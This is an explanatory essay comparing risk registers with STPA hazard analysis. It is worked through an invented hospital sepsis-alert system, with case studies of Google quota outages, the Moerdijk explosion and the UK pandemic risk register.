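The five parts of a complete entry are the controller, the type of problem, the command, the context and the hazard, as in "The nurse silences the alert while the patient has untreated sepsis (H1)." The context is essential because a command that was unsafe in every context would not belong in the design. Silencing an alert, for example, is sensible when the patient is already on the right drug.

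The last question doesn't apply to the nurse's call, because a call is made at a single moment. The first and third questions already cover a septic patient who waits too long. A threshold does stay in force, but leaving it there too long amounts to not setting a new one, which the first question also covers. Leveson and Thomas recommend checking every "does not apply". For example, silencing an alert looks momentary because it takes one press of a button, but the silence may last for hours.

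One cell has no hazard after it. If a patient gets antibiotics before the nurse draws blood, the laboratory may be unable to identify the bacteria, and the patient may stay on a drug that doesn't work. The patient is receiving antibiotics, so H1 as first written does not cover this. An unsafe control action that fits no hazard usually means the list of hazards is incomplete. The team goes back to step one and rewrites H1 as "a patient on the ward has sepsis and is not receiving antibiotics that work against it".

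Published work supports some of the less obvious cells. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt two commercial sepsis models from their published lists of inputs and ran them on hospital records from successive years. It measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. The AUC of models built on one of the two lists fell by 0.08 to 0.20. A major cause was hospitals' move to a new system of diagnosis codes in 2015, and retraining the models without those codes reduced the fall by 0.15. So withholding a new model can be unsafe. However, the rebuilt models are not the commercial ones, and the study didn't allow for retraining that a hospital might have done.

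Deploying a new model can also be unsafe, even when it has more information. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compares plain retraining with an update that also gave a clinical model laboratory results. In one experiment, the fifth of patients with the highest scores were selected for alerts. Among patients without laboratory results who were later admitted to hospital, the share selected was 72 to 80 per cent lower with the update than with plain retraining in each of five racial groups, because patients with results had moved above them in the ranking. Changing how the hospital drew up its alert list closed the gap, while changes to the model only narrowed it.

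Leveson and Thomas describe the four types of unsafe control action as provably complete. That seems fair for commands, which can only be absent, present, mistimed or of the wrong length. People still have to think of the contexts, and one cell of the table may need several. For example, the committee can set a threshold too high or too low, and the two errors lead to different hazards.

The context in each entry should describe the actual situation, not the controller's belief about it, though the two are easy to confuse. "The nurse silences the alert because she thinks the patient is well" mixes the unsafe control action with one of its causes, and leaves out the possibility that she silences it knowing the patient is ill. The team also keeps an entry when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard could fail too. The hospital's routine nursing checks might well catch a patient whose alert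 somebody silenced, but they could fail on the same busy night.

Finally, the team turns each entry into a constraint on the controller, such as "the nurse must not silence an alert while the patient has untreated sepsis." A nurse can't always tell whether a patient has sepsis, so just posting this rule would achieve very little, and the team also needs to know why a nurse would break it.

### Step four: loss scenarios

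Leveson and Thomas look for the causes of a loss scenario in four places. An unsafe command comes from the controller's own behaviour or the feedback it receives, while a safe command can be carried out improperly because of a problem on its path or in the process that receives it. Building these scenarios is the least structured of the analysis's four steps. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers get stuck at this step and partly to give reviewers a way to find gaps.

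Suppose the team starts with the silenced alert. It might write these scenarios:

- **The nurse's behaviour.** The ward has had nine false alerts since midnight. The nurses have got into the habit of silencing each one at once and looking at the patient on their next round, which is two hours away.
- **The nurse's feedback.** The alert gives a score but not the readings behind it. The nurse saw the patient looking well an hour ago, assumes that the score is out of date, and silences it.
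- **The path of the command.** The nurse correctly silences an alert for a patient in bed 11 who is already on treatment. Two patients have just swapped beds and the software still has the old list, so it silences the alert for the wrong one.
- **The controlled process.** The nurse silences an alert after examining a patient who is well at the time. The software then blocks all alerts for that patient for 12 hours, including the ones that should follow when sepsis sets in.

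The nurse did nothing wrong in the last two, and the short training course in the hospital's register would prevent neither, but a developer could fix both. The first requires fewer false alarms, so the team returns to the committee and its threshold. If deliberate attacks are in scope, the team also asks at each of the four places whether an adversary could cause the problem.

A common mistake is to write a factor instead of a scenario. "Alarm fatigue", for example, is a real factor, but it leaves out the two-hour round that turns a silenced alert into a long delay. Leveson and Thomas warn that a list of single factors is little better than an FMEA.

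### How retraining could lower the right scores

The second unsafe control action to examine is the vendor deploying a model that scores some septic patients below the threshold. One scenario starts with the vendor's feedback, which comes from the hospital's records of who had sepsis. If a patient with early sepsis triggers an alert, gets antibiotics quickly and recovers before anyone enters a diagnosis, the records show that the patient never had sepsis. Retraining on those records then lowers the model's scores for similar patients.

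As an invented example, suppose 100 patients a year show the same early signs, and 60 of them have sepsis. Before the hospital had the alert, staff treated these patients late, and all 60 got worse and received a diagnosis. A model trained on those records gives patients with these signs a score of 60 per cent, which is above the 25 per cent threshold, so they all trigger alerts.

In the first year of alerts, staff treat all 100 patients promptly, and 45 of the 60 recover before anyone records sepsis, so the records contain only 15 cases in 100. If the vendor retrains on that year alone, the score drops to 15 per cent and the alerts stop. Without alerts the next year, all 60 such patients get worse and their diagnoses are recorded. The following retraining restores the score, so the alert would work every other year.

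The vendor could instead train on all the records since the year before the alert began. In this example, that would only delay the problem. The score would fall more slowly, to 38, 30, 26 and 24 per cent, and the alerts would stop at the fourth retraining. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study on hospital records in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data only.

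An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the error. The vendor would compare the old and new models on recent records, where 15 per cent of these patients have a diagnosis. The new model predicts 15 per cent and would appear accurate, while the old one predicts 60 per cent and would appear to greatly overestimate the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same problem in a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The hospital's committee could also be misled into raising the alert threshold if it saw that most alerts were followed by no recorded sepsis.

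The vendor also cannot simply discard the treated patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) considers this option for TREWS, a sepsis warning system. Nobody knows what would have happened to the treated patients without antibiotics, but judging the model only on patients who received standard care would bias the sample, because clinicians tend to treat the patients at highest risk.

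*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* comes closest to this scenario. It warns that updating on data changed by a tool's own success may remove useful signals from the model, but it doesn't estimate how likely this is and calls for research to characterise the problem better. The opposite error is also possible, since in the study that *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes, repeated updates could increase false positives even while the AUC looked stable. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, on a system called Sepsis Watch, raises a different feedback loop, in which the tool prompts staff to act on patients who never develop sepsis. If a hospital identifies sepsis in its records partly from antibiotic orders, each of those patients could be wrongly labelled as a sepsis case in the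 next training set.

The team doesn't have to settle which way the error would go. It can require the hospital to mark every patient whom staff treated after an alert, and require the vendor to test each new model on records from before the alert existed. Those records show what happened to patients when no alert prompted staff to treat them.

The other three places in the loop also give scenarios. The vendor's rules may let it release any model whose average accuracy has not fallen, without checking which patients have lost their alerts. The command may go wrong on its way to the software if the hospital installs a sound model with an old settings file, which makes the software misread the blood results. Or the software may run the right model properly, but on a ward that has since started taking vital signs every six hours instead of every four, so the model works from stale readings. In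 the last two cases, the vendor's command was safe when the vendor issued it.

### Google's quota incident

An outage at Google followed much the same pattern as the retraining scenario. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) explain it in STPA terms in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article published by the computing association USENIX. Google gives its internal software services quotas of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer monitors each service's usage and reduces the quota if the service consistently uses less than it was given, so that the resources don't sit idle.

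The control action is to reduce a quota. It is unsafe when the new quota is smaller than the service needs, because the service then runs short of resources. Falzone and Treynor Sloss look for causes in the same four places. The rightsizer might miscalculate, its usage data might be wrong, its command might never reach the quota system, or the quota system might handle the command incorrectly.

The usage information stood out. It came from several data collectors through complicated calculations, and if the result was too low, the rightsizer would cut the quota, as designed. Engineers had put a lot of effort into the rightsizer but understood much less about its input figures.

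In 2021 the rightsizer received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. As a precaution, Google's system held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in if it was wrong, but it sent no notice that the change was pending. The reduction then took effect, and a significant outage followed.

The rightsizer and the delay both worked as designed. A search for broken parts would have found the wrong usage figure, but probably not the missing message to the engineers. That message would have prevented the outage regardless of why the figure was wrong. Google's system was in a hazardous state for several weeks before anything bad happened. Falzone and Treynor Sloss emphasize this interval because it gives people far more time to act than they have once a server goes down.

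Holthaus tells what seems to be the same story but gives no year. In his version, the delay was 30 days, and there were signs of the coming change, but no engineer was monitoring them. The two accounts differ slightly on whether the information was missing or available but unmonitored. The service lost its quota either way, but the remedies differ, because adding another indicator would not help if nobody looked at it.

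Google had a very similar outage in December 2020. According to the company's report, which SecurityWeek quotes, engineers had moved the service that handles user identities to a new quota system that October but left parts of the old one in place. The old parts reported the service's usage as zero, and after a grace period the automated system cut its quota. Google had safety checks against unintended changes, but SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that they did not cover the case where a single service had a reported load of zero. This may be the incident that Falzone and Treynor Sloss date to 2021, although none of these accounts makes the connection.

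Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't say whether the analysis or the outage came first, so the case may depend on hindsight as much as Leveson's reading of Moerdijk does. But they report that Google's engineers have used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many of the company's systems.

In the podcast from Google, Klein gives an example of an analysis done before any accident. Developers had designed, but not yet built, a program to put road closures on Google Maps. The program would compare each new file of closures with the previous file and add whatever was new. Klein and the developers asked how a closure could fail to reach the map. They realised that if an attempt to add a closure failed, the closure would still be in the previous file at the next comparison. The program would find nothing new and never try again, and drivers would get directions across a parade. The flaw was in the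 controller's behaviour, because the program treated its earlier command as if it had worked. The developers fixed this and several other flaws by rewriting the design document.

The hospital could use a delay like Google's, with its defect corrected, by running each retrained model beside the old one for a month before letting it send alerts. That would help only if somebody received a list of the patients who triggered an alert under the old model but not the new one, and had the authority to stop the change. The list adds a line of feedback to the control structure and the power to stop the change adds a control action, so the team would have four more questions to ask.

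## The hazards a register misses because of its form

The hospital now has a register with ten rows and a table of answers to 24 questions about control actions, both for the same sepsis alert. Three questions did not apply and one had two answers, so the table has 22 unsafe control actions to compare with the register's rows.

### The two lists side by side

In the table below, "covered" means a row describes the problem, at least roughly, and its response would help. "In name only" means a row deals with the same subject but leaves out what makes the action unsafe, so staff could carry out the response in full and still have the problem.

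| Unsafe control action | Nearest row in the register | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives no alert for a patient with untreated sepsis | Missed cases | Covered |
| Software alerts for a patient without sepsis while another urgently needs the nurse | False alarms | In name only |
| Alert comes more than an hour after sepsis begins | Missed cases | Covered |
| Alert clears itself before a nurse has seen it | None | Absent |
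| Nurse leaves one alert sounding and it drowns out another | None | Absent |
| Nurse silences the alert of a patient with untreated sepsis | False alarms | In name only |
| Nurse silences the alert before examining a patient who has sepsis | False alarms | In name only |
| Silence continues after the patient gets worse | None | Absent |
| Nurse does not call the physician about untreated sepsis | Untrained staff | In name only |
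| Nurse's call takes the physician away from a patient who has sepsis | None | Absent |
| Nurse calls only after the drug round | Untrained staff | In name only |
| Physician orders no antibiotics for a patient with sepsis | None | Absent |
| Physician orders antibiotics for a patient with no bacterial infection | None | Absent |
| Order takes effect before the nurse has drawn blood | None | Absent |
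| Order ends while the patient is still septic | None | Absent |
| Order continues after the infection has gone | None | Absent |
| Committee sets no new threshold during an epidemic | False alarms | In name only |
| Committee raises the threshold when many septic patients have low scores | Missed cases | In name only |
| New threshold takes effect while the old model is running | None | Absent |
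| Vendor sends no new model after the hospital changes its records | Falling accuracy | Covered |
| Vendor deploys a model that scores some septic patients below the threshold | Faulty update | In name only |
| New model starts before the committee has chosen a threshold | None | Absent |

The register covers three of the 22 STPA findings, nominally covers another eight and omits eleven. One author wrote both lists, so the tally illustrates the comparison and proves nothing. The comparison also favours STPA because it measures the register against STPA's findings. Several of the register's rows, such as the vendor's insolvency, match none of the 22.

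Some of the marks are debatable. A lenient reader might count the late call as covered, because the row on untrained staff mentions slow responses. Five of the eleven absences concern the physician's orders, which a hospital might reasonably leave to its clinical guidelines. But the register completely omits one of the three hazards, a patient receiving antibiotics they do not need. This can happen even when the alert sounds, the nurse calls and the physician acts promptly, so nobody at a workshop would have remembered it as something going wrong.

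### Never thought of, badly written down, or scored away

A register omits any hazard that never occurred to the team, and people reading a list are also poor at noticing what is missing from it. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree, which had seven main branches: the battery's charge, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". They divided 100 imagined cases of a car that would not start among the branches. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

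Removing a branch from the diagram does not make that fault any rarer, so the second group should have counted those cases under "all other problems". Suppose, using invented figures, that the first group put 8 cases there and 40 under the three branches that the second group never saw. The second group should then have put 48 cases under "all other problems". Instead, people put too few cases there and spread the rest among the branches they could see. Fischhoff and colleagues found this in both students and mechanics.

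Later experiments looked into the reasons. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* identifies availability as the broadest problem, meaning that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind. Unclear categories also contribute. A battery drained by vandals, for instance, could go under either of two branches. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

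People in these experiments estimated proportions rather than looking for hazards, so the results can't show how many risks a workshop would overlook. They do suggest that a manager who reads ten sensible rows will feel better informed than he is. A register usually has no row for "all other risks", so the manager has nowhere to record doubt about whether the list is complete. The same bias could affect someone reading the 24 cells of an STPA table, who might not notice that a control action is missing.

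A register can also list a hazard without the details someone would need to act on it. The row on faulty updates has the response "test each update on old records", but doesn't specify which records to use. In the retraining example, a model that no longer alerts for some septic patients would pass a test on last year's records and fail one on records from before the alert existed.

Finally, a team can record a hazard correctly but score it too low. The hospital gave false alarms an impact of 2 because they waste time, and decided to accept them up to an agreed rate. It never scored the harm to a septic patient whose alert a tired nurse silenced. Leveson found a similar problem in the official assessment of the upgraded Black Hawk helicopter. The assessors rated a loss of external communications as relatively unlikely, although lost communication between a Black Hawk's crew, air controllers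 and fighter pilots had been part of a friendly-fire accident in 1994.

### Hazards that do not fit in a row

Some hazards are hard to fit into a row of a risk register, even for a team that avoids careless wording and optimistic scores.

One class of hazards arises when parts work as designed but interact unsafely. Suppose the vendor's next model gives higher scores than the current one, so the committee raises the alert threshold from 25 to 40 per cent for it. The new threshold takes effect on Monday as planned, but the vendor has found a small fault and delays the model by a week. During that week the old model runs with the new threshold, and septic patients who score between 25 and 40 per cent get no alert. A team filling in a register row that starts with "if" would look for an error, and neither the committee nor the vendor has made one.

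Registers tend to miss absent feedback for a different reason. Their rows mostly describe events, and a report that nobody sends is not an event. The committee never receives the monthly review of missed cases, but no row mentions this and it won't appear in the incident log. Feedback can also arrive too late. Even if the committee did receive the review, a bad threshold set on the first of the month could do harm for four weeks before anyone on the committee knew.

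Some actions are safe in one context and unsafe in another. Suppose nurses silence 1,000 alerts a month, and in 995 cases the patient is already on treatment or does not have sepsis. A register row for "nurses silence alerts" can't be given a sensible likelihood, because the act happens 1,000 times a month but is dangerous only five times. The hospital could forbid silencing, which would make the ward unbearable, or accept it, which would leave the five patients untreated. To avoid both outcomes, it has to describe the context those five cases share.

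A register can also miss conflicts between controllers. Suppose the director of nursing owns the row on false alerts, the medical director owns the row on missed cases, and both depend on the same threshold. The committee raises the threshold at the director of nursing's request. False alerts fall from 60 a week to 30, but the software misses two more septic patients a month. The director of nursing reports a success. The medical director sees the increase in missed cases and asks the vendor for a more sensitive model, which brings the false alerts back. Each response makes sense within its own row, yet the two directors could keep undoing each other's work for a year.

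### One winter, several rows

A common cause is a single event or condition that leads to several problems. Winter, for example, could affect three of the ten risks in the hospital's register at once: temporary nurses replace sick colleagues, patients with flu set off false alarms, and the changed mix of patients makes the model less accurate. The three risks have separate rows, scores and owners, and no row lists winter as a cause.

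The effect on the probabilities can be large. Take severe versions of two of these problems: a fortnight in which temporary nurses outnumber the regular ones, and a fortnight in which false alarms come so often that nurses stop answering. Suppose each has a probability of 0.1 in any year. If they are independent, the probability of both in the same year is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If a winter surge tends to cause both, so that the second is 80 per cent likely given the first, the probability is

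0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

That is eight times as high. The difference is even greater if the hospital is worried about both happening at once, because two fortnights that fall at random in the same year overlap only about one time in 13, whereas a surge makes them coincide.

The figure of 0.1 in each row would be correct in either case. The error arises when someone combines the two figures, and the register doesn't show which calculation to use. According to Leveson, assessors usually assume that failures are independent and often don't consider common causes. She adds that checking every combination is usually infeasible. Even counting only pairs, 10 rows give 45 combinations and 200 rows give 19,900.

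### Slow change and safeguards out of reach

The register lists annual retraining as the response to falling accuracy. In the earlier example, retraining on the full history lowered the scores of some septic patients a little each year, until their alerts stopped at the fourth retraining. A reviewer checking the register after the third retraining would have found that the response had been carried out on time and that these patients were still getting alerts. A likelihood score is no help here, because it rates how often an event happens, while the patients' scores fell gradually with every retraining.

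A safeguard is useless if nobody present has the authority to use it. Suppose an epidemic pushes false alarms past the agreed rate on a Friday night. The hospital could raise the threshold or switch the alert off, but only the committee can order either change, and its members have gone home. The director of nursing owns the risk but can only telephone them. The register's owner column records who is answerable for the risk, and a reader could easily assume that person can also act on it.

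### Moerdijk

Several of these classes of hazard combined in the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant. Operators had flushed the reactor with warm ethylbenzene many times. The belief that it would not react with the catalyst rested on a 1977 test at 130°C, according to KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk the report*, an article from the Dutch engineers' society. Over the next 37 years, changes to the plant and an improved catalyst invalidated that result. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, a summary for chemical engineers, explains that the new catalyst contained more of its active metals in oxidised form. The supplier had not explicitly reported the new formulation.

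Someone had considered the reaction and ruled it out, correctly at the time. KIVI's *Boom what happened* summarises a talk in which a Shell safety engineer said that the company's later tests for runaway reactions left this one out because everyone regarded the liquid as inert. A register would handle such a case badly, because a team that had listed the reaction as a risk would have closed the row after the 1977 test, and nothing in a closed row prompts anyone to reopen it when a supplier changes a recipe. Leveson suggests recording the assumption and checking regularly whether the catalyst has changed.

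The operators had poor feedback, much like the nurses on the sepsis ward. Flows and levels were swinging widely and alarms kept sounding, but Marsh notes that the same had happened in earlier restarts, so the operators did not recognise the runaway reaction. The interaction that trapped the gas also lasted longer than necessary, because the line to the flare stayed closed after the liquid level had returned to normal. The operator did not reset it, and the control system had no automatic reset.

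None of these accounts describes Shell's risk register, so Moerdijk is not evidence that a register missed the hazard. Some of the causes also look like ordinary neglect. Marsh lists a failure to properly investigate a similar incident at a sister plant. A better register format would not have helped, because Shell already had that warning and did not follow it up. NL Times' *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (2019) reports that a Dutch court fined Shell €2.5 million for not taking sufficient measures against such an accident.

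### The UK's assessment of pandemic risk

The UK government's national risk assessment is much closer to a register, and its public version is called the National Risk Register. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* examined the editions from the years before the pandemic and found five major flaws, several of which match the classes above.

Officials represented each group of risks by one "reasonable worst-case scenario", and infectious diseases had two. In the 2019 edition, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and make half the population ill, while any other new disease would kill 200 people and cause 2,000 further casualties. No scenario covered a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza. The smaller scenario was based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, although the government's expert advisers had warned that they could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond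 that outbreak. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry disagreed with several witnesses who called Covid-19 an unforeseeable "black swan", because SARS and MERS, both caused by coronaviruses, had already shown what such a virus could do.

The two figures also rested on opposite assumptions about countermeasures. The influenza scenario included none, while the scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The assessments did not always state such assumptions. As a result, officials planned for pandemic deaths without considering whether contact tracing on a much larger scale could prevent some of them.

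Other entries covered the risk in name only. The Welsh Government's corporate register listed pandemic influenza in broad terms in 2014. By 2019 it no longer did, and it used the phrase "disruption event" for every kind of civil emergency. Andrew Goodall, the Welsh Government's most senior civil servant, admitted that the risks "were too generalised, and that probably gave some inappropriate assurance". The UK-wide assessments repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, received only interim plans from individual health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

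The UK government's risk assessments treated emergencies mostly one at a time. A lockdown is a control action that can reduce infections but also harm the economy, and no row in the register covered its side effects. UK output fell by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. The government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had written in July 2019 that the method did not capture connections between risks well enough. The official in charge agreed to explore this, but the pandemic began first.

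The assessments also missed slow change. Poor health and poverty had been making people more vulnerable for years, but the assessments took little account of any vulnerability beyond age and illness. The government now treats such problems separately, and in July 2025 it published an analysis of 26 chronic risks to accompany the register. This suggests that officials also found them hard to fit into a list of events such as floods and cyberattacks.

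Scoring could also remove a risk from the document. The 2014 and 2016 editions excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years, or roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. This rule does not seem to have removed the coronavirus scenario, since the UK Covid-19 Inquiry blames reliance on influenza for that gap. But the rule depends on probability estimates, which are least reliable for rare events, and readers of the finished register cannot see what it removed.

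Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat that produced the assessments, gave the best defence of them. She told the Inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff did not have the capacity to work through several scenarios for each pandemic risk. That constraint was real, and a more thorough method would have required even more capacity.

### Is the format really to blame?

The best objection is that a register can hold any sentence. Someone could turn the 22 unsafe control actions into 22 rows in an afternoon. "If the committee raises the threshold when many septic patients have low scores, those patients get no alert" is a good row, with a condition and a consequence. If the hospital's register lacks it, the fault lies with the workshop, not with the register's form.

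The objection largely succeeds for hazards that nobody thought of. The UK's 2022 national assessment supports the objection, since it added more general pandemic scenarios and remained the same kind of document. Leveson herself proposes using STPA scenarios to inform a risk matrix, which would make little sense if the format made its contents useless. A row can also include context, for example that the patient has untreated sepsis, that the committee never receives the review, or that only the committee can switch off the alert.

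The format probably still affects the search a little. A team that has to give every row a likelihood will be tempted to leave out whatever it can't score, such as a report that nobody sends. But a good facilitator could correct for that, and a more systematic format won't fix a poor search. Expert teams using HAZOP have also missed hazards, including before a fire at a fertilizer plant.

The objection is weaker for hazards that depend on the relation between rows. Even if the hospital's register contained all 22 unsafe control actions, perfectly worded, it would still miss the common cause, because the 0.08 applies to a pair of rows and the register scores each row separately. The conflict between the two directors would also be hard to see, since a reader would have to notice that two distant rows depend on the same threshold. The hospital could add a column for linked rows, but 22 rows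 make 231 pairs, and someone would have to know which pairs to link. A control structure makes the conflict easier to find because the threshold appears in one place, but it would not reveal the winter surge unless somebody wrote that into a scenario.

The UK evidence is consistent with this. Adding a pandemic scenario took one edition, but three years after Vallance's letter, the 2022 assessment apparently still contained nothing on how risks are connected. The format may not be the only reason, since the UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepts that mapping the connections is difficult and needs a lot of resources.

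A register also doesn't show its gaps. In the table of 24 questions, an empty cell shows that the team has not answered something, and a reviewer can ask why. If someone deletes one of the 22 rows from a register, the remaining 21 look just as complete. The same happens when a hospital shortens its list to the ten highest-scoring risks for the board. The context that made an action unsafe is also often cut first, as when "disruption event" replaced influenza.

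A register only partly captures hazards that arise from slow change. A row can describe the retraining problem in full, including the assumption that the records show who really had sepsis. But someone has to check that assumption every time the vendor retrains the model, even in years when a low score has moved the row to the bottom of the list.

Cross-references can reduce the remaining losses, which rewording the rows can't fix. If each row lists the control action and scenario it came from, the hospital can use the register to track owners, budgets and deadlines, and go back to the analysis for everything else. When the vendor next changes how it retrains the model, staff can find the rows that depend on that control action, including closed ones.

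## What control-structure analysis misses and what it costs

Five of the ten rows in the hospital's register match none of the 22 unsafe control actions.

| Row in the register | Why the 24 questions did not produce it | What might have produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Data outage | The questions ask which commands are unsafe, not what causes them | Step four, as a reason why the software gives no alert |
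| Ransomware | The same | Step four, if the team counts deliberate attacks |
| Privacy breach | The team left data leaks out of its losses | A fourth loss in step one |
| Biased performance | Each unsafe control action concerns individual patients, not differences between groups | A loss defined for groups |
| Vendor insolvency | Nobody in the control structure decides whether the vendor goes bankrupt | Possibly nothing |

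The outage and the ransomware attack are probably not real misses, because a team that completed step four would ask why the software might receive no data. The other three are more likely to be real misses.

### Long lists without probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely anything is, which matters much more for the scenarios than for a list of eight hazards. If the hospital wrote one scenario for each of the four places in the loop, its 22 unsafe control actions would give 88 scenarios. Professional analyses can be longer. *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023), a set of slides from the Aerospace Corporation, reports 13 control structures, 69 loss scenarios linked to unsafe control actions, 86 other scenarios and more than 100 mitigations. (The slides' breakdown of the 69 adds up to 83.) The slides sort the mitigations by theme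 but do not rank them, so a manager who had the resources for only ten would not know which to choose.

In one of the hospital's scenarios for a silenced alert, nurses silence everything after a night of false alarms. In another, two patients have swapped beds and the software silences the wrong alert. If the first happened every week and the second once in five years, they would score 5 and 3 for likelihood on the register's scales, but each would still be one entry in the analysis.

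Klein replies in Google's podcast that an accurate probability is very hard to get without many samples. His team ranks loss scenarios by the number of ways they can occur and, more importantly, by what it would cost to prevent them. His colleague Jeffrey Snover calls the MIT approach absolutist. He says that the designers of a nuclear plant have to deal with every scenario, but that this doesn't work for commercial software.

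Ranking fixes by cost makes sense. If a developer can fix the bed-swap problem in an afternoon, nobody needs to know how often it happens. Ranking by the number of ways a problem can happen is weaker, because analysts who split one scenario into three will triple its count, and one path that occurs weekly is worse than ten that occur once a century. For the expensive fixes, the hospital would still need a rough frequency, and its incident log is the obvious place to look.

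### Outside the diagram

The invented hospital left out data leaks because other staff deal with them, but another team might include them. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to a real warning system for sepsis in preterm infants, under development in the Netherlands, and made loss of patient privacy one of the four losses in the analysis. STPA has no rule for deciding which team is right. Once a team has left out a loss, the later steps are unlikely to bring it back.

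A defender of STPA can answer that the omission is at least on record, and that anyone can widen the boundary. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, did so for an app that recommends walking trails, using the language model GPT-4o to help them consider people outside the usual boundary, such as local business owners. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about ten. Some of the 50 also don't meet Leveson and Thomas's definition of a hazard. The lack of a central dashboard, for example, is a missing solution. But Hong and colleagues also found that the app might send walkers into ecologically sensitive areas, which they say they would not have anticipated otherwise. They call the growth of the analysis "unmanageable" without technical support.

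A diagram can also be wrong about what happens inside the boundary. The hospital drew its control structure from the alert policy. Suppose the nurse in charge tells new staff which alerts to ignore, and nurses text a physician they trust instead of calling the one on duty. Neither habit is in the policy, so the diagram has no arrows for them and the team doesn't ask about them. A good facilitator would ask nurses to correct the diagram, and the team could then add the nurse in charge as another controller.

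Influence between equals is harder to represent as control and feedback. If two physicians talk each other out of ordering antibiotics, neither has given the other a command. Describing every relationship as control and feedback loses some of what happens when people decide together. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their own version of the method shares this limit. In their sepsis case, physicians and developers worked together on the model, and the analysts recorded that collaboration as an input and an output because neither group controlled the other.

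The vendor's insolvency fits poorly for a different reason. Bankruptcy isn't a control action, so the analysis has no action to question. The table does include the consequence, which is that the vendor sends no new model after the hospital changes its records. If the hospital has prepared for a missing model, its patients are protected whatever the cause, but that preparation doesn't replace every response to insolvency. The register's response was a contract clause giving the hospital the source code, and the hospital has to negotiate that while the vendor is still solvent.

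A change in the law raises the same difficulty. Suppose a new law requires a physician to confirm every alert before a nurse may act on it. The team could draw the legislature at the top of the diagram, but it can't constrain a legislature, and it couldn't use the four questions to find out which laws are coming. Someone who reads the news could add the risk to a register in a minute.

### Different analysts and full tables

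Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that the analysts' views and values affect the result. For the sepsis case, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist. Besides privacy, the losses listed were harm to the infants, lost time and damage to the physician's reputation. A neonatal nurse might also have listed unnecessary blood tests on very small babies. Defenders of STPA usually reply that a workshop's list depends just as much on its participants, and that readers of an STPA can trace each finding back to a loss and dispute it. Traceability is an advantage, but it covers only what the analysts wrote down.

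Leveson and Thomas's claim of completeness covers only the four questions. The answers can still be thin.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool in which a language model proposes the control structure. Ordinary code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of question, and the model has to fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why the question does not apply. They ran the tool with models from five companies on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183.

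The tool had asked both models every question. With four questions per control action, a list of 183 needs at least 46 control actions, while a list of 45 needs only 12. The shorter lists may come from sparser diagrams or from more answers of "not applicable". A third model, DeepSeek-V3, broke off partway through eight answers, and the tool recorded those as "not applicable" too. A reviewer could find these cases in the tool's log, but the finished table shows them as ordinary "not applicable" answers.

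Rismani and colleagues warn that a poorly conducted analysis can give outsiders false assurance or help justify an unsafe design. A risk register carries the same danger, but few people would mistake a short one for proof that a system is safe.

### Learned models, open-ended uses and harms to groups

An engineer can read a conventional program's specification and say what the program will do. The developers of a learned model choose its data and architecture, but they do not control what it learns and sometimes do not understand it, as Rismani and colleagues point out. They found that this limits how tightly an analyst can draw a boundary around the model itself.

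The hospital's team could work out the retraining problem because it follows from how staff make the records. Suppose the model had instead learned to give low scores to patients whose blood samples went through one laboratory machine. The table would still include the case where the model scores some septic patients below the threshold, but nothing in it would point to the machine. Somebody would have to find that link by testing. The team can use STPA to require the test and specify who must see the results, but STPA cannot replace the test.

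A general-purpose model is also harder to analyse because it has no fixed list of uses. The sepsis alert has only six control actions because it does one job. If the hospital gave its staff a chatbot, a nurse might use it to translate for a patient and a pharmacist might use it to check a dose. Each use has its own hazards, and staff would soon find new uses. Analysts usually choose one use to study. Hong and colleagues analysed a trail-finding assistant that runs inside ChatGPT, and Rismani and colleagues analysed image generators as artists use them to make storyboards. We can learn little from their results about other uses of the same models. Rismani and colleagues expect that mapping who controls what will also help with AI agents, which act with less supervision, but none of their cases involved an agent.

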